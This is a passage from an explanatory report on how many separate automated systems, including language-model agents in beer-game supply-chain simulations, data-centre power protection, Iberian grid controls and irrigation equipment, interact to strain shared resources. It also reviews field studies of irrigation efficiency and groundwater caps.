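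Timing also had a larger effect than saving water. Lunstad and Sowby modelled a third case in which the controllers also used 30% less water, and the peak fell by 65%. Saving 30% without changing the days would cut the peak by only about 30%. A 30% saving is optimistic for ordinary households, since the review *Smart Irrigation Controllers in Residential Applications* (2023) puts the typical saving among general users at 15%. With that saving, the staggered schedule would reduce the peak by about 57%.

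People often choose the same watering hours even without a shared default setting. The city of Spanish Fork, Utah, reports on its *Smart Controller Project* web page that demand on its irrigation network peaks between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., when most residents water their gardens. The city asks them to schedule their sprinklers using a map and an address table, which spreads demand over the day and steadies the pressure. For some addresses, this means watering in the daytime, when there is less wind.

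A utility can also have customers' sprinklers shut off remotely. *Peak Day Water Demand Management Study* (Mayer and Smith, 2017) describes tests that New Jersey American Water ran in August 2016 at 15 homes in and near the borough of Rumson, which had received free internet-connected sprinkler controllers. On two hot, dry days, the controller company sent an instruction to stop watering for 24 hours. In the first test, 14 homes stopped, and the other customer overrode the instruction by hand.

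Mayer and Smith estimate that each stoppage reduced demand by 84,000 gallons (about 320 cubic metres), or 5,600 gallons per home. They inferred this from past bills because the utility read the meters only once a month. They also estimate that cutting demand by one million gallons a day would take 500 to 1,700 homes, which implies only 600 to 2,000 gallons per home. The trial homes used unusually large amounts of water and were in a wealthy area that the utility had selected for its high outdoor water use. The utility had hoped to recruit at least 30 homes but found 15 after months of letters and phone calls.

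Stopping every sprinkler for a day could just move the peak to the next day. In the trial, run by the consulting firm WaterDM, watering resumed at all 14 homes the next day. Controllers that track soil moisture would water for longer to make up the deficit, so if thousands of them stopped on Friday, Saturday's demand could be higher than Friday's would have been. WaterDM's page *Peak Day Water Demand Management Study* recommends scheduling irrigation to match the utility's water production instead of shutting systems off for a day. The firm also considers remote shutdown useful during fires and burst mains.

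### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

Food reaches shops through a chain of separate businesses, whose software increasingly places the orders. The standard model of such a chain is the beer game, a teaching simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they decide only how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to make. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill on time. Only the retailer knows what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks.

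The game reliably produces the bullwhip effect, and a simplified chain without delivery delays shows how the swings in orders grow. Each tier expects next week's sales to equal this week's and keeps one week of expected sales in stock. Customers buy 100 units a week before week 1 and 105 a week from then on.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
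|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 110 | 140 |
| 4 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

In week 1 the retailer orders 105 units to replace what it sold and 5 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees an order of 110, assumes sales have risen by 10 and orders 120. The increase doubles at every tier, so a 5% rise in purchases leads to an 80% jump in production and then a near shutdown. Each business ends up with only 5 more units in stock than before.

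Any of these four ordering rules, applied directly to the customers' purchases, would produce one order of 110 and orders of 105 after that. If all four tiers could see the customers' purchases and set their stock targets accordingly, the factory would make 125 units in week 1 and 105 each week from then on.

Delivery delays make the swings worse, because a player whose order hasn't arrived may order the same goods again, much as the canal gates corrected the same shortage several times. Surplus fresh food may also spoil, and a grower who planted for orders of 180 can't reduce the crop when the next order is for 20.

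### Language-model agents in the beer game

Two groups have replaced the human players with language-model agents. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, told each agent to minimise its own costs over 20 weeks. Customers bought a random amount between 0 and 8 units each week. The researchers ran each arrangement 32 times, with and without showing the agents every tier's stock and unfilled orders.

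| All four agents | Total cost, own data only | Total cost, shared data | Order variance, own data only | Order variance, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 487 | 407 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 58.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 567 | 412 | 31.4 | 13.7 |

The variance of the customers' purchases is about 6.7, and agents that passed on every order unchanged would produce roughly the same variance. All eight averages in the table are at least twice as high.

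Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents are much steadier than people, but the typical basic agent was only slightly steadier than the typical person. People's average variance in earlier experiments was more than 1,000, mostly because of a few very erratic players. The median variance for people using only their own data was 20 in one experiment and 31 in another, compared with 19 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for GPT-4.1. The basic agents' main advantage was that they avoided the most extreme orders.

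Giving a reasoning model to just one of the wholesaler, distributor or factory, and leaving the other three agents unchanged, lowered that agent's costs but raised the chain's total cost. Upgrading only the retailer helped moderately. A company that bought better software for its own warehouse could therefore lower its own costs while raising those of the whole chain.

Two kinds of reinforcement-learning controller produced a statistically significant bullwhip effect, while a simpler rule that adjusts orders to recent demand did not ($p = 0.37$). The controllers, like people, gave too little weight to goods already on order, which the simpler rule subtracts automatically.

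Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, measured how much results vary when the same game is repeated under the same conditions. In every run, customers bought 4 units a week for four weeks and then 8 a week. The table covers 30 runs of 25 weeks for each arrangement. Variation is the standard deviation of cost as a percentage of the average cost.

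| Agents | Average cost | Variation between runs | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

GPT-5 mini's average costs were 33% lower than those of student teams that played under the same conditions, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. But a company runs its supply chain only once, and GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average.

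The differences between runs were small at the retailer and grew towards the factory, and they tended to grow over time. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so the agents' own inconsistency was enough to create it. The researchers also tried asking the model 10 or 100 times for each decision and using the most common answer. This didn't help, which suggests that the model lacked a sound ordering policy and that random variation in its answers was not the main problem.

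The spending cap worked better. It prevented panic buying by limiting each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, and it reduced average cost by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper gives two conflicting figures for Qwen-3 4B, 22% (used in the table) and 3%. A real company would have to set its cap without knowing future demand, and a cap set too low would block justified orders.

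The two papers report different results from sharing data. In Jiang and colleagues' game, every team in the table had lower costs when its agents could see everyone's stock and unfilled orders. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock data brought little benefit and often made the swings worse, although showing all the agents the current customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%. The games and models differ, but the prompts may also explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues told only the agents with shared data to make "globally optimal decisions", so some of the improvement may have come from the instruction to consider the whole chain.

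Training produced the largest gains, but only when one model learned from all four tiers. Each tier then ran its own copy of that model using only local information. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each tier on that tier's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training.

Long and colleagues attribute this failure to training on local costs. That explanation is incomplete, because their best joint training also scored each decision by the later costs of the tier that made it. The clearest remaining difference is that the successful version trained one model on the experience of all four tiers. If this difference explains the result, rival companies might stabilise a chain by using the same model, without agreeing on a common goal. They would then also share the model's mistakes, and the experiment did not test how such a chain performs under an unfamiliar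 shock.

### Missing operators, owners and resources

None of these simulations includes the people who would supervise the software. A factory manager who received an order for 180 units after months of orders for 100 would probably phone the distributor. But people also panic, as the student teams' high costs in the beer game suggest, so human supervision could dampen the swings or amplify them. Even in the small New Jersey trial, one customer in 15 overruled the controller.

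These simulations also mostly leave out competition between owners. In the beer game, no company can change its supplier or raise its prices. Long and colleagues list price changes and rationing among the known causes of the bullwhip effect. Buyers who expect a supplier to ration scarce goods order more than they need. Their simulated chain has fixed prices and only one buyer at each tier, so neither cause can occur. In MARLIN, one team designs and trains all the controllers, although in many basins the dams belong to different agencies, companies or countries.

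The simulations also cover one resource at a time. The beer game has no crops or water supply, so an 80% jump in production puts no extra pressure on a river. Lunstad and Sowby's model includes electricity, and in their case with 30% water savings, peak power fell by 28% and energy costs by 13%. But the model treats electricity only as an expense, and the change in pumping has no effect on the power grid. MARLIN takes farm demand from records, so its farms can't switch to groundwater when the simulated river runs low.

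## What power grid incidents show

Some of the best evidence on how separate automated systems fail together comes from electricity grids. Thousands of separately owned machines supply power to a grid, draw power from it and protect themselves from it. Instruments on the grid record events to the millisecond, so investigators can work out what disconnected, in what order and often why. Few rivers have comparable instruments. The grid also powers water pumps and food refrigeration, so a power failure can cause water or food problems within hours.

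### Six voltage dips in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in the zone of Dominion Energy, which supplies most of Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, reconstructed the 82 seconds that followed in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025.

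When a power line short-circuits, automatic equipment disconnects it and then reconnects it, because many faults clear by themselves. In this incident the fault was permanent, so every attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit. The equipment at each end of the line made three attempts. The two ends made their first attempt at the same time and their later attempts at different times, so there were six faults in total, including the original one. The protection equipment cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, as it should. During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of its normal level.

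| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds | Dips in the preceding minute, including this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

Over the same period, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own protection systems, rather than the utility's equipment, disconnected them by switching to backup power, as they do whenever the voltage dips. Most battery systems return a site to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but many data centres also count the dips. If the count reaches a limit, typically three within one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand.

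When the count reached three, about 16 seconds after the first dip, roughly 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and this counting rule.

Either the utility or the data centres could have avoided the disconnection with a small change. The line waited about 15 seconds before its second round of attempts and a minute before its third. If it had waited a minute both times, the count would never have passed two. The highest count was four, so a limit of five would also have kept those data centres connected. But the utility had chosen its timings and the data centres had chosen their limits without reference to each other. In separate tests, the line would have cleared every fault and the data centres would have kept computing without interruption.

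No single site accounted for much of the lost demand. Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, that the demand came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, each drawing between 2 and 85 MW. Without the largest, the grid would still have lost more than 1,400 MW of demand. The sites briefly behaved as if the correlation between them were close to 1, as in the bottom row of the table for the 1,000 irrigation controllers.

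The sudden drop in demand meant generators were briefly producing more than customers used, which pushed the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz. The frequency took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rose to 7% above normal because the lines were carrying less power, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. NERC considered neither change dangerous at that size, but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grew. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not of this much demand.

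### A larger loss in 2026

The risk did increase. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a line of the same voltage out of service in Northern Virginia. The line's protection again worked properly. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, and the loss of their demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. This account comes from preliminary findings that PJM, the region's grid operator, published after a meeting on 6 August.

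PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves, and says it is the largest event of this kind in its history. Demand across the PJM region fell by almost 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes (NERC's standard allows 30), and no wider failure followed.

The second wave makes the 2026 incident a small cascading failure, because more than a quarter of the disconnected demand dropped off in response to what other data centres had just done. In 2024, each data centre could have responded to the dips independently of the others.

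Little had changed in the two years between the events. Another 1,500 MW had disconnected in the same zone in February 2025. Texas regulators had approved a rule requiring large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, but it applied only in Texas and took effect ten days after the Virginia event. Federal regulators had ordered NERC to write mandatory standards only six days before the Virginia event. PJM expects the requirements on staying connected in 2027, after a first phase of rules that will not include them.

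Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, says the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in a Power Magazine commentary, *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), that the 2024 equipment was not too sensitive and that nobody had coordinated the two protection schemes. Savalia's explanation fits 2024 well but 2026 less well, because PJM describes a single fault before the first wave, and a rule that waits for three dips would not respond to one. Fixing the counting rule after 2024 would therefore probably not have prevented most of the 2026 loss.

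Savalia also explains that so many sites responded alike because companies copied the same reference designs from one campus to the next, which gave the sites similar settings. Each owner also had a good reason to choose cautious settings, since switching to a battery costs almost nothing and a crashed row of computers is very expensive, while the grid bears the consequences of the switch. Gordon described the same incentive in fisheries, where a new boat's owner ignores the catch that other boats lose.

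### How high voltage spread across Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that the blackout had no single cause and was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

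The mechanism depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage nearby. It does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control it locally. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a power line both produces and absorbs it. In simplified form, a line's net output is

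$$Q = aV^2 - bI^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ is the current, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that line. When a line carries less current, the second term shrinks and $Q$ rises. This raises the voltage, which makes the first term larger too.

Power stations can counteract rising voltage by absorbing reactive power. But Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW, for example, would absorb only 12 at 60 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. High voltage could also make a plant disconnect. This would raise the voltage further for the remaining plants, because the disconnected plant would stop absorbing reactive power and the lines would carry less power.

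In the half hour before the collapse, the grid moved closer to this spiral. Power swung back and forth across the network in two episodes, and investigators traced the first to the control software of a renewable plant. Operators calmed the swings with standard measures. They reconnected lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some of the coils that absorb reactive power. All three steps also raised the voltage, though it was still within limits at 12:32. The next 84 seconds went as follows.

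| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output, and smaller ones reduce output or disconnect | about 700 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
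| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | rising quickly |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The remaining link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | all |

The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about a second after that. Several controls might have slowed the spiral, but each had a weakness. At 12:32, 42% of Spain's capacity in absorbing coils was unused. Staff had to connect the coils manually and did not have time. About half of the equivalent equipment in France switches automatically, according to Bialek. Conventional power stations in Spain absorbed less than they should have, and the rules imposed no penalty for this. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that many rooftop solar units also disconnected, and that neither the national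 operator nor the local networks could see or control them.

In Portugal, by contrast, wind and solar plants above 1 MW help to control voltage, and no generators disconnected until 12:33:18, when the surge from Spain arrived. Portugal also has a lower voltage limit, so the difference in plant controls may not be the whole explanation.

### Why shedding load could not stop the collapse

When a grid's frequency falls, generators are normally producing too little power. As a last defence, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers until supply and demand match again. Spain and Portugal both had such a scheme, and both worked as designed.

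The load-shedding schemes were designed for a different emergency. Frequency fell because high voltage had already disconnected so many generators. Cutting off customers reduced the current in the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage further. However, Bialek reports that blocking the scheme would not have prevented the blackout, because the collapse was already too far advanced. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, states that shedding load tends to worsen overvoltage, although that part of the review does not concern this event in particular.

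The official criteria for an incident also failed to capture the danger before the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the largest in Europe in over 20 years. European rules count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds before the grid collapsed. The earlier power swings did not meet any of the criteria either.

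### Interaction or fault

Part of the Iberian cascade came from ordinary faults. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke requirements, and that some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than they were supposed to withstand. Correct settings would have kept those plants running longer.

It is less certain whether that would have kept the grid running, and the parties have a lot at stake in the answer. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blames plants that disconnected wrongly and power stations that failed to absorb enough reactive power. EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasises the operator's role. It finds that the number of large power stations scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025, and that operators made more than a hundred manual switching changes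 that morning. Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into both the operator and the companies in April 2026.

ENTSO-E's panel is a better guide than either, although it too included a Red Eléctrica employee. Its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout did not affect. According to Power Magazine's summary of the panel's report, none of the weaknesses would have caused the collapse alone, and simulations show that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. That reserve depends on the whole grid, so correcting one plant would not have supplied it.

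The blackout therefore involved both faults and an interaction effect. The wind and solar plants with fixed absorption are the clearest part of the interaction, because the rules required them to operate that way and they could all have passed an inspection that morning. The problem is probably not limited to Spain. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a later ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

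### Dry taps and empty shelves

The blackout interrupted water supplies in several parts of Spain. HPA Center's *Power blackout shows vulnerability Spanish water supply* (2025), which reprints an article from Water News Europe, gives the most specific account. In Barcelona, pumps failed and the highest neighbourhoods lost water. In Almería province, electrical failures stopped the Carboneras desalination plant, and the authorities had to restore supply to 140,000 residents. A second desalination plant stopped, which left the town of Roquetas de Mar without drinking water.

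Water took longer to return than electricity. Spain's transmission grid was fully working again by about 4 a.m. on 29 April, but Roquetas did not get its water back until that afternoon. The second plant needed five to six hours to start producing again once it had power.

Other cities were less affected. Blue Community's *Cadiz Had Water During The Blackout* (2025) reports that Cádiz kept its supply throughout, though pressure was lower on upper floors, and that 16 staff worked across the city. Bluefield Research's *Spain’s Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) found that recovery times depended on whether utilities had backup systems and how well they worked. This agrees with the network models, in which a pump with its own generator no longer depends on the grid. The Catalan Water Agency has since drawn up a plan to keep water flowing for 24 hours without grid power, according to Diari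 Catalunya's *ACA implements plan to guarantee water supply during future blackouts*.

The documented effects on food were in shops. People in Valencia, Zaragoza, Madrid and Seville queued for bottled water and other basics, supermarkets ran out, and some shops limited what each customer could buy. The customers all responded to the same news at the same time, with no software involved. None of these accounts mentions spoiled stock or damaged crops, although the outage lasted up to 16 hours, long enough to ruin refrigerated food.

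In this documented case, interacting automated systems disrupted a water supply. The systems were protective relays and plant controls following fixed rules, so the case doesn't provide the missing evidence on AI. The accounts describe damage passing from electricity to water, but not water failures harming the grid in return, which can happen in the models of interdependent networks.

### Thermostats that wake up together

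Demand can synchronise even when no power line has failed. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Lee and Zhang, 2022) examined data from 2,200 New York homes whose owners had agreed to share their thermostat records. *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds* (Rives, 2022) reports that average energy use in these homes rose 40% at around 6:05 on winter mornings, an hour before daylight. Many of the thermostats were scheduled to turn up the heating just before people woke.

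That figure measures how sharp the morning rise was, but not how much of it the thermostats caused, because people with manual controls also turn up the heating when they get up. Zhang told Utility Dive at the time that the grid did not yet have this problem, since few homes used electric heat pumps. The study was a warning about what would happen if many more homes switched to electric heating and kept the same schedules.

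Earlier simulations show that synchrony can persist long after its cause. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) modelled 10,000 devices that switch on and off to hold a set temperature. Normally their cycles are out of step, so total demand is almost constant. When the researchers shifted every device's target by 1 °C at the same moment, total demand swung widely for several hours. If the devices are air conditioners and the target goes up, most switch off together, the rooms warm at similar rates, and the devices come back on at similar times.

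Soil-moisture controllers could do the same over days. During a drought, a supplier might lower the moisture threshold on every controller it has sold. The valves would all stay closed while the soil dried to the new level, and then many would open within the same day or two.

Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, developed a way to break up such swings without a central controller or communication between devices. They proved that it works for identical devices and found in simulations that it also damps the swings in mixed groups. A similar method would suit irrigation, where neighbouring controllers rarely share data, but someone would have to install it in controllers whose owners would each gain little from it.

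### How far this carries over to rivers and soils

The systems in these incidents mostly followed fixed rules. A relay acted at a set voltage, a counter stopped at three, and a solar plant absorbed a fixed share of its output. Such systems can harm a shared resource without learning, planning or competing. The incidents provide little evidence about how learning controllers would behave. A controller that responded to rising voltage would have helped Spain, and ENTSO-E recommends that kind of control. But a controller that keeps learning may behave differently by the time investigators study it, whereas they can simulate fixed rules once they have the settings.

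Speed is the largest difference between grids and natural resources. The Virginia data centres disconnected 16 seconds after the first dip, and the Iberian grid collapsed within a minute and a half. In the invented river basin, the same kind of sequence took four days, long enough for a reservoir operator to call the city. Rivers and soils also store water, while a grid has to balance supply and demand almost instantly. A chain reaction as fast as the Iberian one is therefore implausible in a river, and one in an aquifer might take decades.

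A falling water table is easier to overlook than a blackout, and a lake that has turned turbid may stay that way for years, whereas Spain's grid was working again within 16 hours. Water and ecosystems often change slowly enough to leave people more time to respond, but that time is useful only if somebody is measuring the combined effect of the automated systems and has the authority to act on it.

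City water networks are the most similar to the grid, because pipe pressure responds quickly when many valves open. Even there, an automatic shutoff can either worsen or relieve the original problem, so its effect has to be checked. In Spain, each power plant that disconnected made the problem worse. A farm pump that shuts off when pipe pressure is low helps the pressure recover, because it stops taking water. But hundreds of such pumps could cause trouble if they shut off together and then restarted together, much as the data centres turned a dip in voltage into a surge.

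The evidence on how owners choose settings is relevant however fast a system operates. Data-centre companies copied one another's designs and protected their own equipment first, and some Spanish power stations apparently kept the manufacturer's default settings. Farms and water utilities buy equipment in much the same way. Incident reviews cannot show how often such choices lead to harm, because they cover only the occasions when something went wrong.

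Incidents on rivers would also be harder to investigate than those on power grids. ENTSO-E's panel had 49 experts and legal authority to investigate, but it could not establish why most of the plants in the third large loss disconnected. The utility in the New Jersey sprinkler trial, by comparison, had only monthly meter readings.

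## Field studies of irrigation, rivers and crop markets

Researchers don't have records of rivers and aquifers as detailed as those of power grids, so they usually study the effects of many separate decisions by comparing places that changed with places that did not, or one place before and after a change. Farmers made most of the decisions in the irrigation studies. Dams and futures markets rely more on automation, but most of it follows fixed rules.

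### How a farm can save water that the basin loses

Suppose a river brings 150 units of water a season to a farm, which withdraws 100. The crops consume 60. The other 40 run off the field or seep into the ground and rejoin the river downstream, where other people use them. *Irrigation efficiency* is the share of withdrawn water that the crops consume, so this farm's efficiency is 60%. New sprinklers raise it to 80%.

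| | Old system | New system, same crops | New system, thirstier crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm takes | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Crops consume | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| Returns to the river | 40 | 15 | 18 |
| River below the farm | 90 | 90 | 78 |

With the same crops, the farm takes a quarter less water, but its downstream neighbours receive the same amount as before. Only the stretch between the farm's intake and the point where the water returns has more water. In the last column, the farmer uses part of the saved water to grow crops that need more of it. The farm's meter shows a 10% saving, but the basin loses 20% more water than before.

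The break-even point is easy to find. A farm that takes $W$ at efficiency $e$ consumes $eW$. If efficiency rises from $e_1$ to $e_2$, the basin loses more water unless

$$W_2 \le \frac{e_1}{e_2}\,W_1$$

In the example, $e_1/e_2$ is 0.75, so any saving of less than 25% at the farm increases the basin's loss.

This arithmetic holds only if somebody can reuse the water that escapes from the field. Nebraska Extension (2023) explains that much of it soaks past the roots and recharges either the aquifer it came from or a shallower one. Spray that evaporates in the wind and seepage into groundwater too salty to use are lost to everyone, so preventing those losses does save water.

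Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018) argue in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* that higher efficiency rarely makes more water available to cities or ecosystems. Their article reviews existing evidence and doesn't estimate an effect of its own. Three of the researchers describe some of the cases in a summary for Atlas of Science, *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*. In Rajasthan, India, subsidised drip irrigation increased the water that farmers applied and consumed locally. In two Moroccan basins, it reduced the recharge of aquifers that were already overused. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded in a 2017 study, based on data from 13 countries, that technology alone would not reduce farming's water consumption, according to Policy Forum's *Five steps avoid global water tragedy*.

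Liu and colleagues' irrigation agent reduced the water applied by 51%, but the benefit to a basin would depend on how much of that water used to flow back into it.

### Subsidised nozzles in Kansas

The best-known test of the paradox comes from western Kansas, where farmers pump water from the High Plains Aquifer. From the late 1990s, public programmes paid farmers up to 75% of the cost of better irrigation equipment. Most of the conversions added "dropped nozzles" to centre pivots, the long sprinkler arms that rotate around a field. The nozzles hang just above the crop, so less spray evaporates or drifts away.

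In *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) evaluated the conversion. The data, described in an earlier conference version (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2010), cover about 20,000 wells a year from 1996 to 2005 and record how much each well pumped, for which crops and through what equipment. Engineers usually rate flood irrigation at about 70% efficient, standard pivots at 85% and pivots with dropped nozzles at 90%.

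Pfeiffer and Lin found that, for a given set of crops, wells feeding standard pivots pumped about 15 acre-feet a year less than wells used for flood irrigation. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres, and the average well pumped 129 acre-feet.) Wells feeding pivots with dropped nozzles pumped only 11 acre-feet less than those used for flood irrigation, so the more efficient nozzles brought no further saving. Corn growers with dropped nozzles also irrigated about 26 more acres of corn per plot than those with flood irrigation. When the estimates included such crop changes, both kinds of pivot were associated with more pumping than flood irrigation.

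That comparison can't show which came first, because a farmer who already plans to plant corn has more reason to buy good sprinklers. The researchers therefore used each county's subsidy funding as an *instrument*, something that affects the choice of equipment but should affect pumping only through that choice. They estimated that a 1% increase in the share of land under dropped nozzles raised the water extracted per farmed acre by 1.7%, compared with standard pivots. The *rebound effect*, the part of an expected saving that extra use cancels, was above 100%.

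The result depends on an instrument that is valid only if officials didn't send more money to counties where pumping was about to rise anyway. If they did, the nozzles would look worse than they were. Pfeiffer and Lin allowed for changes in the depth to groundwater, but concede that they couldn't test this assumption directly. Their account of the mechanism is convincing because farmers had a clear incentive. *Paradox on the plains* (Lin 2013) reports that farmers also used the savings to irrigate poorer soils. However, the conference paper finds that the total irrigated area stayed roughly constant, which makes the switch to crops that need more water the more important change.

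Kansas farmers had legal limits on their pumping throughout this period. Each water right sets a maximum annual quantity, but a farmer who pumps less than the maximum can use the difference on other crops or another part of the field. Such limits prevent a rebound only when they are tight enough to change how much farmers pump.

The automation here was mechanical. The pivots moved themselves, but farmers chose the crops and the amount of water. An AI controller that made watering cheaper or more precise would give them the same reason to plant corn, even if it carefully rationed water to each field. Farmers may also keep equipment for its convenience, whether or not it saves water. Slides from K-State Research and Extension on a sensor project in central Nebraska report that 95% of participants kept the remote link to their pivots after the subsidy ended because it was convenient.

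### The return flow that disappeared in Idaho

Farmers along the Henrys Fork, a tributary of the Snake River in Idaho, switched from flooding their fields to using sprinklers over several decades. Morrisett, Van Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *The irrigation efficiency trap*, combined 20 interviews with aerial images and 45 years of flow records. They measured how much water the canals diverted and how much the river regained along its course, mainly from irrigation water seeping back.

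| Average per year, million cubic metres | 1978–2000 | 2001–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted from the rivers | 1,374 | 1,063 |
| Regained by the rivers | 322 | 23 |
| Net withdrawal | 1,052 | 1,041 |

Farmers diverted 311 million cubic metres less water each year, but 299 million less flowed back to the rivers, cancelling 96% of the apparent saving. Some stretches of river that used to gain water from the ground now lose water to it.

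Besides the change in equipment, the natural flow of the rivers fell by 15% between the two periods, and there was no similar unconverted basin for comparison. The researchers still found a decline in diversions when their statistical models allowed for natural flow. It is less certain that crops now consume more water. Morrisett and colleagues infer this from the unchanged net withdrawal and from regional studies, but net withdrawal also includes groundwater that leaves the watershed. No new land came into production, but farmers said that the sprinklers gave them higher yields and sometimes an extra harvest.

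The interviews also include a case of farms affecting one another directly, in a district called the Egin Bench. Farmers there used to irrigate from below, by raising the water table until it reached the roots. This works only if enough neighbours do it. Around 1980 one farmer switched to sprinklers, which lowered the local water table and made the old method impractical for others. Those farmers bought sprinklers too, and more farmers did so later because they wanted the same yields. Centre-pivot sprinklers covered 22% of the district's irrigated land in 1988 and 73% in 2000.

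A test of that first farmer's sprinklers would have found no fault, but each conversion reduced the seepage that held up the shared water table, and this damaged the neighbours' method. This resembles an interaction effect between automated systems, except that people made every decision. The story comes from farmers' recollections, and nobody knows why the first farmer switched.

### A cap that saved water in Sheridan County

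One success in Kansas began in 2013, when irrigators in the Sheridan-6 area, in the northwest of the state, adopted a legally enforceable limit on their water use, of a kind the state had introduced the year before. They allowed themselves 55 inches of water per eligible acre over five years, an average of 28 centimetres a year and about 20% less than they had used historically. Meters recorded the pumping from every well.

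*The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) compared 169 wells inside the area with 199 wells up to three miles outside it, from 2003 to 2023. It used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change outside from the change inside, so the effects of dry years and crop prices shared by both groups largely cancel out. The study also adjusted for rainfall, crops and fixed differences between wells. Water use per acre inside the area fell by 16% relative to the wells outside, and pumping costs fell by $5.48 an acre. The irrigated area didn't change significantly. Earlier studies over shorter periods had estimated reductions of 23% to 31%.

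| Total groundwater use, acre-feet | Inside Sheridan-6 | Neighbouring wells |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the cap | 126,200 | 120,231 |
| 2013–2017 | 85,361 | 113,924 |
| 2018–2022 | 88,674 | 110,593 |

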